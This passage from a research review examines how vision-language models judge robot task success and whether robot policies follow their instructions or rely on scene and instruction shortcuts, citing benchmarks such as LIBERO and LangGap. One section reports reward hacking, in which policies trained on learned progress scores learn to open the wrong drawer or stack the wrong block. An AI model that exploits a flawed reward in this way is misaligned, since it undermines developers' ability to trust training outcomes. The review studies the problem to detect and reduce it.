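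Models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. On one set of 30 failed kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 Flash missed 18 failures in the main test and 13 in a later run, so its rate of false successes on this set was high but unstable. Developers sometimes try to counter this bias in the prompt. For example, *SOLE-R1* (2026) prompts Gemini models to give a conservative estimate when they are unsure.

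Navasardyan and colleagues informally read some of the reasoning that Gemma-4-31B wrote before its wrong answers. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, yet the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer. The model's reasoning raised the question of whether the toy was in the drawer or just at it, but the model chose success without resolving it. The first error looks like a failure to see what happened, and the second like a failure to apply the instruction to an uncertain scene. Because the reading was informal, the researchers don't know how common each kind of error is.

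A comparison with text could help to separate errors in seeing what happened from errors in judging whether it fulfils the instruction. An experimenter could give a model the video in one trial and a written description of the same events in another. If the model judged the description correctly but not the video, its main difficulty would be in seeing what happened. The description would need careful wording, because "the apple missed the bowl" gives away the answer. None of these studies of robot video includes that comparison.

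### Can models follow progress during an attempt?

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that interprets video and makes plans for robots. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* describes two ways the model tracks a task. In moment finding, the model gives the time at which something happens, such as a cup becoming full. In progress classification, it rates how complete the task is at the end of a video, using five brackets from 0–20% to 80–100%.

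Hansen and Xu (2026) call the model "a step change in video understanding" in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. A timing error of one second hardly matters after a robot has put a cup down, but it can cause a spill while the robot is pouring. The five progress brackets cannot show that a robot has finished, because the top one covers both a completed task and one that is only four-fifths done. To check for completion, a developer can use the guide's example prompt, which has the model either give the time the task was completed or answer that it never was. Before relying on this answer, the developer would need to know how often the model reports success after a failure.

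Liang and colleagues tested 27 ways of scoring progress on 1,117 videos of real robots, covering 52 tasks. Human annotators labelled when the robot completed or undid each part of a task, and the researchers compared these labels with the models' scores at one-second intervals. They questioned general-purpose models in two ways. In one, the model compared two images taken one second apart and said whether the robot had moved closer to the goal or further away. In the other, it scored every second of the whole sequence.

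| Model | Setbacks found, image pairs | Reported setbacks that were real, image pairs | Setbacks found, whole sequence | Reported setbacks that were real, whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.5% | 32.6% | 24.4% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33.1% | 26.4% | 23.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38.4% | 28.7% | 19.6% | 68.8% |

Even these recent models missed more than 60% of the setbacks. The labels make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because about half of the setbacks are points where an attempt fails and the labelling rules withdraw the temporary credit they gave while the robot was trying. A model that sensibly gave no credit for the attempt would have none to withdraw, and the test would count that as a miss.

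Wrong destinations are a clearer weakness. Of the 54 setbacks that followed a placement in the wrong location, general-purpose models detected 4% to 35% when given image pairs and at most 6% when given whole sequences. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion. A neat placement in the wrong basket looks like progress unless the model checks which basket the instruction named, whereas a dropped object looks like a setback under almost any instruction.

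Models judged whole attempts better than individual moments. In 28 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's final score picked out the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Liang and colleagues also tested models on 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right motion without the required effect, or broke a condition of the instruction. They counted a false success when a failed attempt scored at least as high as the median completed attempt at the same task. The false-success rate was 3% for the specialised model Flora-Rewarder, 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5. It was 56% for *TOPReward* (2026), which scores an attempt by the probability a model assigns to the task being complete, and 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised model. With only 34 attempts, the differences among the best models could be due to chance.

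A common test of progress models misses these problems. It checks whether scores rise with time in successful videos, so a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect result. RoboReward-4B's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with elapsed time on this test, but the model found only 4.4% of the setbacks.

The camera's position also limits what any model can judge. In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed the drawer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera, which never showed the bottle opener going in. From the wrist camera alone, the best answer would have been that the outcome was unclear.

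Liang and colleagues report that none of the systems could answer that a video did not show the task. On 22 videos that showed none of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models reported progress for 55% to 99% of the image pairs. But the prompt allowed only the replies "closer" and "further". When the same models scored whole sequences, they mostly left the score unchanged, so the false reports of progress came largely from the form of the question.

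### Can models connect an instruction, a movement and its result?

A robot also needs to identify which movement will produce the intended result. *ActionEQA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 8,795 multiple-choice questions made from recordings of real robots. The questions use images from before and after a movement instead of video. They describe the action as an instruction ("put the lemon on the plate"), a motion ("tilt clockwise around X-axis") or a motor command of seven numbers for position, rotation and gripper. In half of the question types, the model sees the first image and the action and picks the resulting image. In the others, it sees both images and picks the action.

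Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 34 models, with 58.4% overall, compared with 95.6% for people. These are its scores on the largest set of recordings, BridgeData V2, where guessing would give about 25%:

| Form of the action | Picking the result: Gemini | Picking the result: people | Picking the action: Gemini | Picking the action: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 75.6% | 99.6% | 77.1% | 99.4% |
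| Motion in words | 42.2% | 97.7% | 44.4% | 95.7% |
| Motor command | 51.8% | 97.3% | 71.3% | 93.7% |

The models had the most trouble with motions described in words, especially rotations. Bao and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is linking these descriptions to three-dimensional space. They also found that models were generally better at identifying which action had happened than at predicting its result.

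The scores for choosing a motor command may overstate understanding. Bao and colleagues made the wrong options by editing the correct command, for example by reversing its signs or reordering its numbers. A model could therefore do well by choosing the option most like the others, without using the images. Claude Opus 4's results on BridgeData V2 fit this explanation. It chose the right command 74.2% of the time but the right description of the motion only 24.8% of the time. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

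### What happens when the score becomes a reward?

A progress score can supply a reward at every step of training. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model that estimates progress from the instruction, a starting image and a short stretch of video, and uses changes in the estimate to shape the reward. In the usual formula, the extra reward for one step is

$$r_t = \gamma\, p_{t+1} - p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the estimated progress and $\gamma$, at or just below 1, discounts later rewards. If $\gamma = 1$, the rewards add up to the final estimate minus the first. Suppose the instruction is "close the drawer", but the model's score rises from 0 to 1 as the robot opens it. The robot then earns a total reward of 1 for opening the drawer. The instruction still says "close", but the training teaches "open".

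Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a less obvious version of this problem. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, rewarding it with scores from Robometer, a model that judges attempts from eight video frames. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, which would normally suggest that the training had worked, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. When the researchers used the simulator's own record of task completion as the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 1.6, an increase small enough to be chance. Training with a second video model, RoboReward-8B, caused the same problem.

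The explanation comes from how this kind of training changes a policy, the model that chooses the robot's movements. If training rewards high scores but penalises moving far from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy produces an attempt $\tau$ with probability

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the attempt's score, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong one in 14.1%, and failed in other ways in the rest. Suppose the scores double the weight of both kinds of opening relative to the other failures. Successes then rise to 26.2% and wrong-drawer openings to 21.5%. Scoring successes slightly higher wouldn't prevent this, because both outcomes replace attempts with much lower scores.

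Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random attempt that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall figure hid this weakness because most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise.

The effect carried over to a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran each kind of policy for 120 trials after training it in simulation.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
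|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record of completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with edited frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

For the last row, they re-rendered each attempt with every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, then had Robometer score the new frames. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress, so it earned little reward. This is easy in a simulator, which records where everything is, but training on real camera footage would require software that could edit the images to put those objects back.

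Developers can also look for the problem before training by checking whether the starting policy's wrong-object attempts score higher than the attempts they would replace. Luo and colleagues tried this on a block-stacking task with three arrangements of the blocks. The check predicted trouble in one arrangement, where training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%. Wrong stacks did not increase in the other two.

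## Do robots follow the words or the scene?

A robot that opens the wrong drawer may have misinterpreted its instruction or barely used it. Ordinary tests often don't show which, because a robot can pass most of them while ignoring its instructions.

The most widely used test of VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Researchers usually report results on four suites of ten tasks. The Spatial suite varies where the objects stand, the Object suite varies which objects are present, and the Long suite has tasks with several stages. The Goal suite keeps one scene and varies only the task. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations for training. Many recent models succeed in more than 95% of trials.

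*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests robots on the same tasks used for training. The instructions and objects are the same, and the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see. Outside the Goal suite, a layout usually has only one task, so a robot can work out what to do from the images alone.

### How well can a robot do without its instruction?

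Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, put a limit on what a robot can achieve by ignoring language. Suppose $k$ tasks share a scene, researchers test them equally often, and each trial completes at most one of them. A robot that ignores the instruction completes task $i$ with the same probability $p_i$ whichever task the instruction names. Its average success rate is therefore

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \le \frac{1}{k}.$$

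With ten tasks per scene the limit is 10%, but with one task per scene it is 100%.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) deleted the instruction to measure directly whether robots follow the words or the scene. They tested several open models, including OpenVLA-OFT, which has 7 billion parameters, and π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7.

| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
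|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | deleted | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | given | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π0.5 | deleted | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |

Without instructions, both models scored almost exactly the 10% limit on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did as well without the instruction as with it. The older π0 averaged only 18.5% without instructions, so models differ in how much they need them. Some of π0's failures may come from the blank instruction itself, which is unlike anything in the training data.

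Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on OpenVLA-OFT in *LIBERO-Plus* and reported a large loss only on the Long suite. The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, and it is hard to see how a robot could choose the right one without an instruction, so the result from Fang and colleagues is more believable for that suite.

Zhou and colleagues give examples of the same behaviour. A robot told "xxx" instead of "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" made nearly the same movement and picked up the salad dressing. When the researchers removed the bottle, the gripper closed where the bottle usually stood. The examples come without a count of how often each happened.

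High LIBERO scores are also a poor measure of what a model gained from its earlier training. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a model scored 97.4% on LIBERO without an extra stage of pre-training on robot and image-text data, and 97.2% with it. On CALVIN, which tests the robot in an unfamiliar environment, the extra stage raised the average number of tasks completed in a row from 3.67 to 4.09 out of five.

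### What happens when only the instruction changes?

A counterfactual test changes only the instruction or only the scene, to see which one drives the robot's behaviour. LangGap keeps LIBERO's layouts and adds 59 new tasks. For example, the robot might have to pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl, or put the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate. Hou and Zhao ran π0.5 on the new tasks and the 40 original ones, with 20 trials per task.

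| What changed | Tasks | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original tasks) | 40 | 800 | 93.8% |
| The object to pick up | 38 | 760 | 29.3% |
| The destination | 13 | 260 | 0% |
| The relation that identifies the object, such as "to the right of the plate" | 5 | 100 | 11.0% |
| The action, from moving a bowl to opening a drawer | 3 | 60 | 31.7% |

π0.5's success rate across all the new tasks was 21.4%. It never succeeded when the destination changed, even though the movements weren't entirely new, since other LIBERO tasks involve putting a bowl on a stove or a cabinet. When the object changed, its success rate ranged from 0% on some tasks to 80% on others. Hou and Zhao think π0.5 did well where a new instruction happened to resemble something in its training.

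Three other models scored lower on the new tasks, with π0 at 8.6%, SmolVLA at 6.4% and π0-FAST at 2.7%. But all three failed more than half of the original tasks in this study, so their low scores are weaker evidence of how well they follow language.

Hou and Zhao then trained π0.5 on demonstrations of some of the new tasks. After training on a single new task, its success rate on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%, but it could have done this by memorising the movement. After training on five new tasks and one original, it succeeded on the five new tasks 28% of the time. When the training included all 40 originals, that rate fell to 4%. Hou and Zhao call this dilution, which would make sense if most of the demonstrations come from scenes where the robot can succeed without the instructions. They see this as a fundamental difficulty for VLAs, but the experiment was modest. They trained small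 additions to the model's weights on one graphics card, and each of the last two scores comes from 50 trials.

LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues' benchmark, also assigns new but feasible instructions to familiar scenes. It has 50 tasks, with 50 trials each. In some, the instruction names an object that was only part of the background in training. Others require several steps or include objects that the model never saw during fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues recorded whether the robot followed the instruction and whether it did the scene's original task instead.

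| Model | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Touched the original object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four models completed the original task more often than the one in the instruction. A model takes a scene shortcut when it does the task usually seen in a scene, regardless of the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did this in more than three-quarters of trials.

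The familiar object seems to draw the robot towards it. When Fang and colleagues removed that object from one set of scenes and kept the new instructions, three of the models touched the named object in 64.4% of trials on average, up from 39.0%. They completed 40.0% of tasks, up from 20.0%. An emptier scene is also easier to work in, which may account for part of the gain.

### Did the robot choose wrongly or just fumble?

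LangGap records only success, so π0.5's score of 0 out of 260 doesn't show whether the model chose the wrong destination or failed to reach the right one. Fang and colleagues separate choice from execution by measuring a grounding rate, the share of trials in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction.

For π0.5, the grounding rate was 30.8% and the success rate 13.2%, so more than half of the trials that reached the right object still failed. Poor execution therefore explains some of the failures. But poor execution alone wouldn't lead π0.5 to complete the original task instead, as it did in 60.9% of trials.

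Touching an object is an imperfect sign of intention. In one suite, π0 touched the named object in 70.9% of trials and the original object in 37.1%, so it touched both in at least 8% of trials. A robot can also brush against an object on its way to another, or pick up the right object and take it to the wrong place.

Fang and colleagues also tried to strengthen the influence of the words on a finished model. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and one without it, $a_{\text{uncond}}$, then exaggerates the difference:

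$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}}).$$

With $\omega = 1$, the model moves as usual. When $\omega$ was 1.5 and $a_{\text{uncond}}$ came from a separate model trained without instructions, π0.5's grounding rate rose from 30.8% to 46.3% and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. OpenVLA-OFT needed $\omega = 3$ and still completed only 2.1% of the named tasks. The method has little to amplify if the words barely change a model's movement.

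### What do moved objects and reworded instructions show?

The LIBERO-PRO benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 with 50 trials per task. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) averages OpenVLA's results over the four suites. The model scored 97.0% on the original tasks and 97.3% with reworded instructions, but 0% when the objects were moved and 0% when the task was changed.

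Only changing the task tests whether a robot pursues a new goal when the instruction gives it one. The high score for reworded instructions is weak evidence of language understanding, because rewording leaves the correct movement unchanged and a robot that ignored the words would do just as well. The score for moved objects is also weak evidence about language. It shows that OpenVLA had learned where to reach instead of looking for the object.

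Published scores for changed tasks are hard to interpret because, according to *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), they depend on which instruction the test software gives the model. If the software passes on the original instruction while checking for the new goal, a robot that obeys the instruction will fail. Zhou and colleagues' formal definition of a changed task replaces the success condition but keeps the same symbol for the instruction, though this may only be loose notation. On LIBERO-PRO's public leaderboard, π0.5 averages about 1% on changed tasks. Singh and Kanjilal cite an independent re-test in which it averaged 26% when given the instruction stored with each changed task. That is still far below its score on the original tasks, but it is not a total failure to respond to language.

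Newer models have made progress on changed tasks. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 20.4%, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports between 31% and 58% depending on the suite. Singh and Kanjilal's RageVLA reached 52% with only 0.21 billion parameters. They trained it on 132,610 simulated demonstrations, made by moving and rotating objects, transferring tasks to other scenes and paraphrasing instructions. The same scene can appear with several tasks in this data, so the model needs the words to tell them apart. The result suggests that the weak gains in LangGap's training experiments came partly from a lack of varied data.

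In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues tested ten models while varying the camera angle, the robot's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the layout or the wording of the instructions. Rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, the second-smallest loss among the seven kinds of change. Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but a model that did so wouldn't do worse when only the wording changed. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points and OpenVLA-OFT lost 15.6, so the wording affected both, even if not in the right way.

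LIBERO-Plus gives stronger evidence by changing the target named in the instruction while keeping the scene the same, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. The finished benchmark has 10,030 tasks, and part of it measures how well robots tolerate rewording. A recent model, *ΔWAM* (2026), scores 91.2% on that part. Tolerating rewording is useful for a robot whose owner might phrase the same request in many ways, but the score doesn't show that the robot would switch to the tomato sauce when asked.

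### What did GR00T-N1.6 learn about "red"?

A robot can also respond to every word of an instruction without connecting the words to objects. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* (April 2026) tests this in a simulated coffee-making task. The robot had to take either a red or a blue object, one of which was at the top and the other at the bottom. The instruction identified the object by position or by colour. The researchers then recombined instructions and layouts that the models had seen separately in training. The objects and movements were all familiar, so a wrong choice was unlikely to come from a lack of skill.

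| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

The percentages show how often the robot grasped the right object. All are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 trials per instruction.

In GR00T-N1.6's training, the red object was at the bottom, so "red" went with a downward movement. When the researchers put the red object at the top, the robot still moved down and took the blue one. A robot that ignored the instruction and always took the same object would be right for one colour and wrong for the other, averaging 50%. GR00T-N1.6 averaged 5%, so its choice did depend on the word but was nearly always wrong.

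Linking words directly to movements can also explain the model's perfect scores on position. "Top" calls for an upward movement in any layout, so a model that does this will succeed without identifying an object. The 100% score is therefore not good evidence of grounding. A household robot might similarly learn that "red" means "reach left" if the red cup always stood to the left of the blue one in training.

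The other two models failed differently. Being-H0.5 favoured the top object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 performed close to chance and often stopped moving early, perhaps because the word and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out.

The three models were trained slightly differently. For GR00T-N1.6, the researchers froze the image encoder and the backbone, because training the whole model on this small dataset damaged what it had already learned. They trained only the action expert and the layers that connect the parts. The link between "red" and a downward movement must have formed in those trained parts, even though the backbone's knowledge of colour words hadn't changed.

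The models also failed because of habits they had learned about the order of steps. They were trained to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0% to 15% of trials, compared with 40% to 75% for the trained sequences. They tended to start with the burger, as every training sequence had.

### When during a task do the words matter?

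A robot receives the same instruction at every step, but it may need the words only when choosing where to go. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this by translating the instructions in the LIBERO benchmark into nine other languages. The two models they tested, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, scored about 97% in English, but their average success in the other languages ranged from 50.8% to 65.3%.

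Success fell most where the scene gave the least information about the task. On the Goal suite, it fell to between 6.4% and 16.8%, close to what a robot would get by picking one of the ten tasks at random. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT still scored 97.6% in French and 97.8% in Spanish. An instruction the model can't read can also lower success more than having no instruction. On the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored between 49.2% and 64.0% in the nine languages, compared with 83.2% when Fang and colleagues deleted the instruction. However, the two teams may not have used identical versions of the model.

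To find the steps that depend on language, Dong and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change in the words or in the image would alter the next movement. At step $t$, the ratio is

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}} + \epsilon},$$

where $g_t^{\text{lang}}$ is the average sensitivity to the language vectors, $g_t^{\text{vis}}$ is the average sensitivity to the image vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The ratio was high at some steps and low at others. At steps with a high ratio, translating the instruction also tended to change the model's internal vectors most.

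The researchers then examined 100 failed trials and identified the first unrecoverable error in each. The robot failed while moving to the target in 53 trials, while grasping in 18 and while placing the object in 10. Most failures began before the placing stage, which is consistent with the robot having chosen the wrong target.

Dong and colleagues shifted π0.5's internal vectors towards those recorded during English trials, but only at steps that depended heavily on language. This raised the model's average success rate in the nine languages to about 80% to 82%. Correcting every step raised it to 79% to 82%, so this experiment gives little support to their view that the problem is mainly one of timing.

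Training experiments give better evidence that some steps matter more than others. When Dong and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on Chinese instructions using only the half of the steps that depended most on language, it scored 85.5%, close to the 86.8% it scored with every step. With a random half, it scored 44.9%, which is lower than the 51.7% it scored before this training. Training on the random half therefore probably also damaged the model's movements, making the difference between the two selections look larger than it should.

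### Do real robots behave the same way?

Almost all of these results come from simulation, and from open models that researchers fine-tuned on small, repetitive datasets. Such narrow fine-tuning may teach a model to neglect language it would otherwise use. None of the tests includes recent commercial VLAs such as Gemini Robotics 2.5. Models with broader training, such as π0.7, may behave differently. Physical Intelligence has run its own language tests on π0.7.

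Fang and colleagues checked their findings on a real Franka arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of a main task in each scene and one demonstration of each alternative, then ran ten trials per instruction. The main task was to pick up a can of Coke in one scene and the middle one of three identical cups in another.

| Instruction | Went for the named object | Went for the usual object |
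|---|---|---|
| Pick up the Sprite | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Pick up the Fanta | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Pick up the cup on the left | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Pick up the cup on the right | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The scene shortcut therefore appears on real robots, but its effect depends on what the words have to distinguish. π0.5 nearly always reached for the right drink, even though the cans had the same shape. It may have recognised the brands from its earlier training, which wouldn't help it choose among identical cups. The shortcut also affected when the robot stopped. After learning to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, it often moved both when told to move only the apple.

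The researchers who ran the coffee test found similar problems on an SO-101 arm. They gave the π0.5 model 100 demonstrations of putting either a lemon or all the fruit into a basket. If the lemon was already in the basket, the robot often froze instead of moving on to the mangosteen. If the mangosteen was missing, the robot packed the lemon and then grasped at the spot where the mangosteen usually was.

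Both teams built the bias into their training data, so these trials show that a real robot can learn the shortcut, but not how often household robots would. A few demonstrations of the alternatives can weaken the shortcut. Without any, Fang and colleagues' robot put a cup on the plate in 3 of 10 trials and in the basket in none. With two of each, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials for both. Its success with the left and right cups rose less, from none to 4 and 2 out of 10.

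## Why can a robot locate the right object and still reach for the wrong place?

A robot that reaches for the wrong place may not have found the named object in its camera images, or it may have found the object but moved somewhere else. These failures look alike to an observer but need different fixes. Both can start in the training data, because most demonstrations never require a robot to connect a word with an object's current position.

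### How can training data make the words useless?

If every demonstration on a certain counter ends with the red cup in the sink, the sight of the counter gives away the instruction. If $v$ is the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action, the entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who can see the scene. The mutual information $I(a;\ell \mid v)$ measures how much the instruction then helps to predict the action. It can't exceed that uncertainty:

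$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

When the scene leaves no uncertainty about the instruction ($H(\ell \mid v) = 0$), a robot that ignores the words can still succeed in 100% of trials. Now suppose that, in the same scene, half the demonstrations put the cup in the sink and half put it on the shelf. The scene then leaves one bit of uncertainty, and by Hou and Zhao's limit, a robot that ignores the words succeeds in at most 50% of trials, however skilled it is.

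*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) uses the inequality above to argue that data in which the scene determines the instruction prevent a model from learning to depend on language. This claim is slightly too strong, because training on such data neither rewards nor penalises a model for reading the words, so a model that already uses language could keep doing so.

They tested the argument by training a VLA without any instructions, so the absence of an instruction was familiar to the model, unlike in Fang and colleagues' deletion test.

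| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 simulated tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

On RoboCasa, the model given instructions scored only 3.2 points higher than the model without them, and with 1,200 trials per model, some of that difference could be chance. In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten tasks share the same scene, so a model without instructions can't tell which task is wanted and should succeed at most 10% of the time on average. The model tested without instructions scored almost exactly 10%.

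The results on more varied data are harder to interpret. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the training error was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues consider these errors close and conclude that visual shortcuts exist even in varied data. But the instructions in these recordings evidently did add information. Leaving them out raised the error by more than half, and in an unfamiliar simulator, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the one with instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time.

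Demonstrations also contain far more images than instructions. A demonstration with $T$ camera frames supplies $T$ images and $T$ actions but only one instruction, and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) argues that this imbalance pushes models towards predicting movements from vision alone.

### Can a training objective reward listening?

LangForce tries to get more use out of existing data by rewarding a model when the instruction makes a difference to the action. The quantity it aims to increase is

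$$\log \frac{p(a \mid \ell, v)}{p(a \mid v)} = \log \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}.$$

The left side measures how much more probable an action becomes once the model has the instruction. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which measures how much more probable the instruction becomes once an observer has seen the action. For example, if a robot moves towards the cup, an observer should find it easier to guess that the instruction was about the cup.

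Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens to the backbone and pass only their vectors to the action expert. During training, the model processes each example twice. In the image-only pass, the new tokens come before the instruction, so they can draw only on the image. In the full pass, they come after it and can draw on both. The model learns to predict the demonstrated movement in both passes, and an extra term in the training objective rewards the model when the tokens from the image-only pass help the backbone predict the instruction. At run time, only the full pass is used, so the method doesn't slow the robot down.

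In the unfamiliar simulator, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The new tokens alone brought it to 57.5%, and the two passes without the extra term brought it to 61.3%, so the extra term contributed a little under half of the gain. On a real arm, the method raised success at picking up a named vegetable from 71 to 97 of 120 trials. When the block was a colour missing from the robot's own demonstrations, success rose from 2 to 9 of 30 trials.

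These gains support the theory only indirectly. The tokens in the image-only pass depend only on the image, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The extra term therefore doesn't measure the quantity in the formula, and it may help for some other reason. The formula is also limited, because when the scene fully determines the instruction, both probabilities on the right are 1 and the quantity is zero whatever the robot does. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks.

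### Which shortcut does each model take?

A robot can depend heavily on its instruction and still not look for the object. Suppose "pick up the tomato sauce" always came with the same reach in training. The instruction then almost determines the movement, and the scene adds little:

$$I(a; v \mid \ell) \le H(a \mid \ell) \approx 0.$$

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, observe that in most of LIBERO, either the scene or the instruction alone is enough to identify the task. A model can fit such data with a scene shortcut, inferring the task from the scene alone, or with an instruction shortcut, going to where the named object stood in training. Finding the object in the current image would fit the data equally well, so the data don't favor it over the shortcuts.

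Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They chose five scenes from LIBERO's Object suite and asked for an object other than the scene's usual target. In each scene, the named object's location, the place it had occupied in training and the usual target's location were all different. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

| Model | Trials | Scene's usual target | Named object's training place | Named object | Elsewhere |
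|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut, and the three π models mostly took the instruction shortcut. All six nearly always failed to reach the object, so success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

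*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result for π0.5. It also tested requests for other objects in scenes from the Object suite, and π0.5 headed for the scene's usual target in 86.5% of trials. The choice of requests probably explains part of the disagreement. Each target in this suite stood in one of only two places during training. If the usual target now stands in the named object's training place, both shortcuts lead to the same object. Zhang and colleagues excluded such requests, while Jiang and colleagues asked for every object in each scene except the usual target.

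Chen and colleagues found further evidence that instructions can retrieve familiar movements. They changed the instruction or the layout in 381 trials of π0.5 and had an annotator label what the robot did. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of trials, did another task from its training in 15%, and followed the change, at least approximately, in 27%. When they changed several parts of an instruction from the Goal suite at once, the robot switched to a different trained task in 21 of 30 trials, so it was not simply ignoring the instruction.

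Yet vision still guided the arm. In nine trials, the researchers swapped the named object with another, then moved that other object 10 cm away from the named object's original position. The robot picked up the wrong object every time, but it reached for that object at its new position. It had therefore chosen the wrong target and used the camera to reach it, rather than replaying fixed coordinates.

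### What happens when researchers block each pathway in π0.5?

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 could still find an object after it was moved. They measured how much attention went from the object's name to each patch of the main camera image. In PaliGemma, the model from which the π models descend, this attention follows an object to its new position, and it did so in π0.5 too. When the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of the name's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Averaged over nine objects, patches showing the moved object received 6.4 times as much attention as the average patch when the instruction named that object, but only 1.3 times as much when it named something else. In π0, those patches received 0.8 times the average when the instruction named the moved object.

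To test whether this attention affects the movement, the researchers blocked two routes from the instruction to the action expert.

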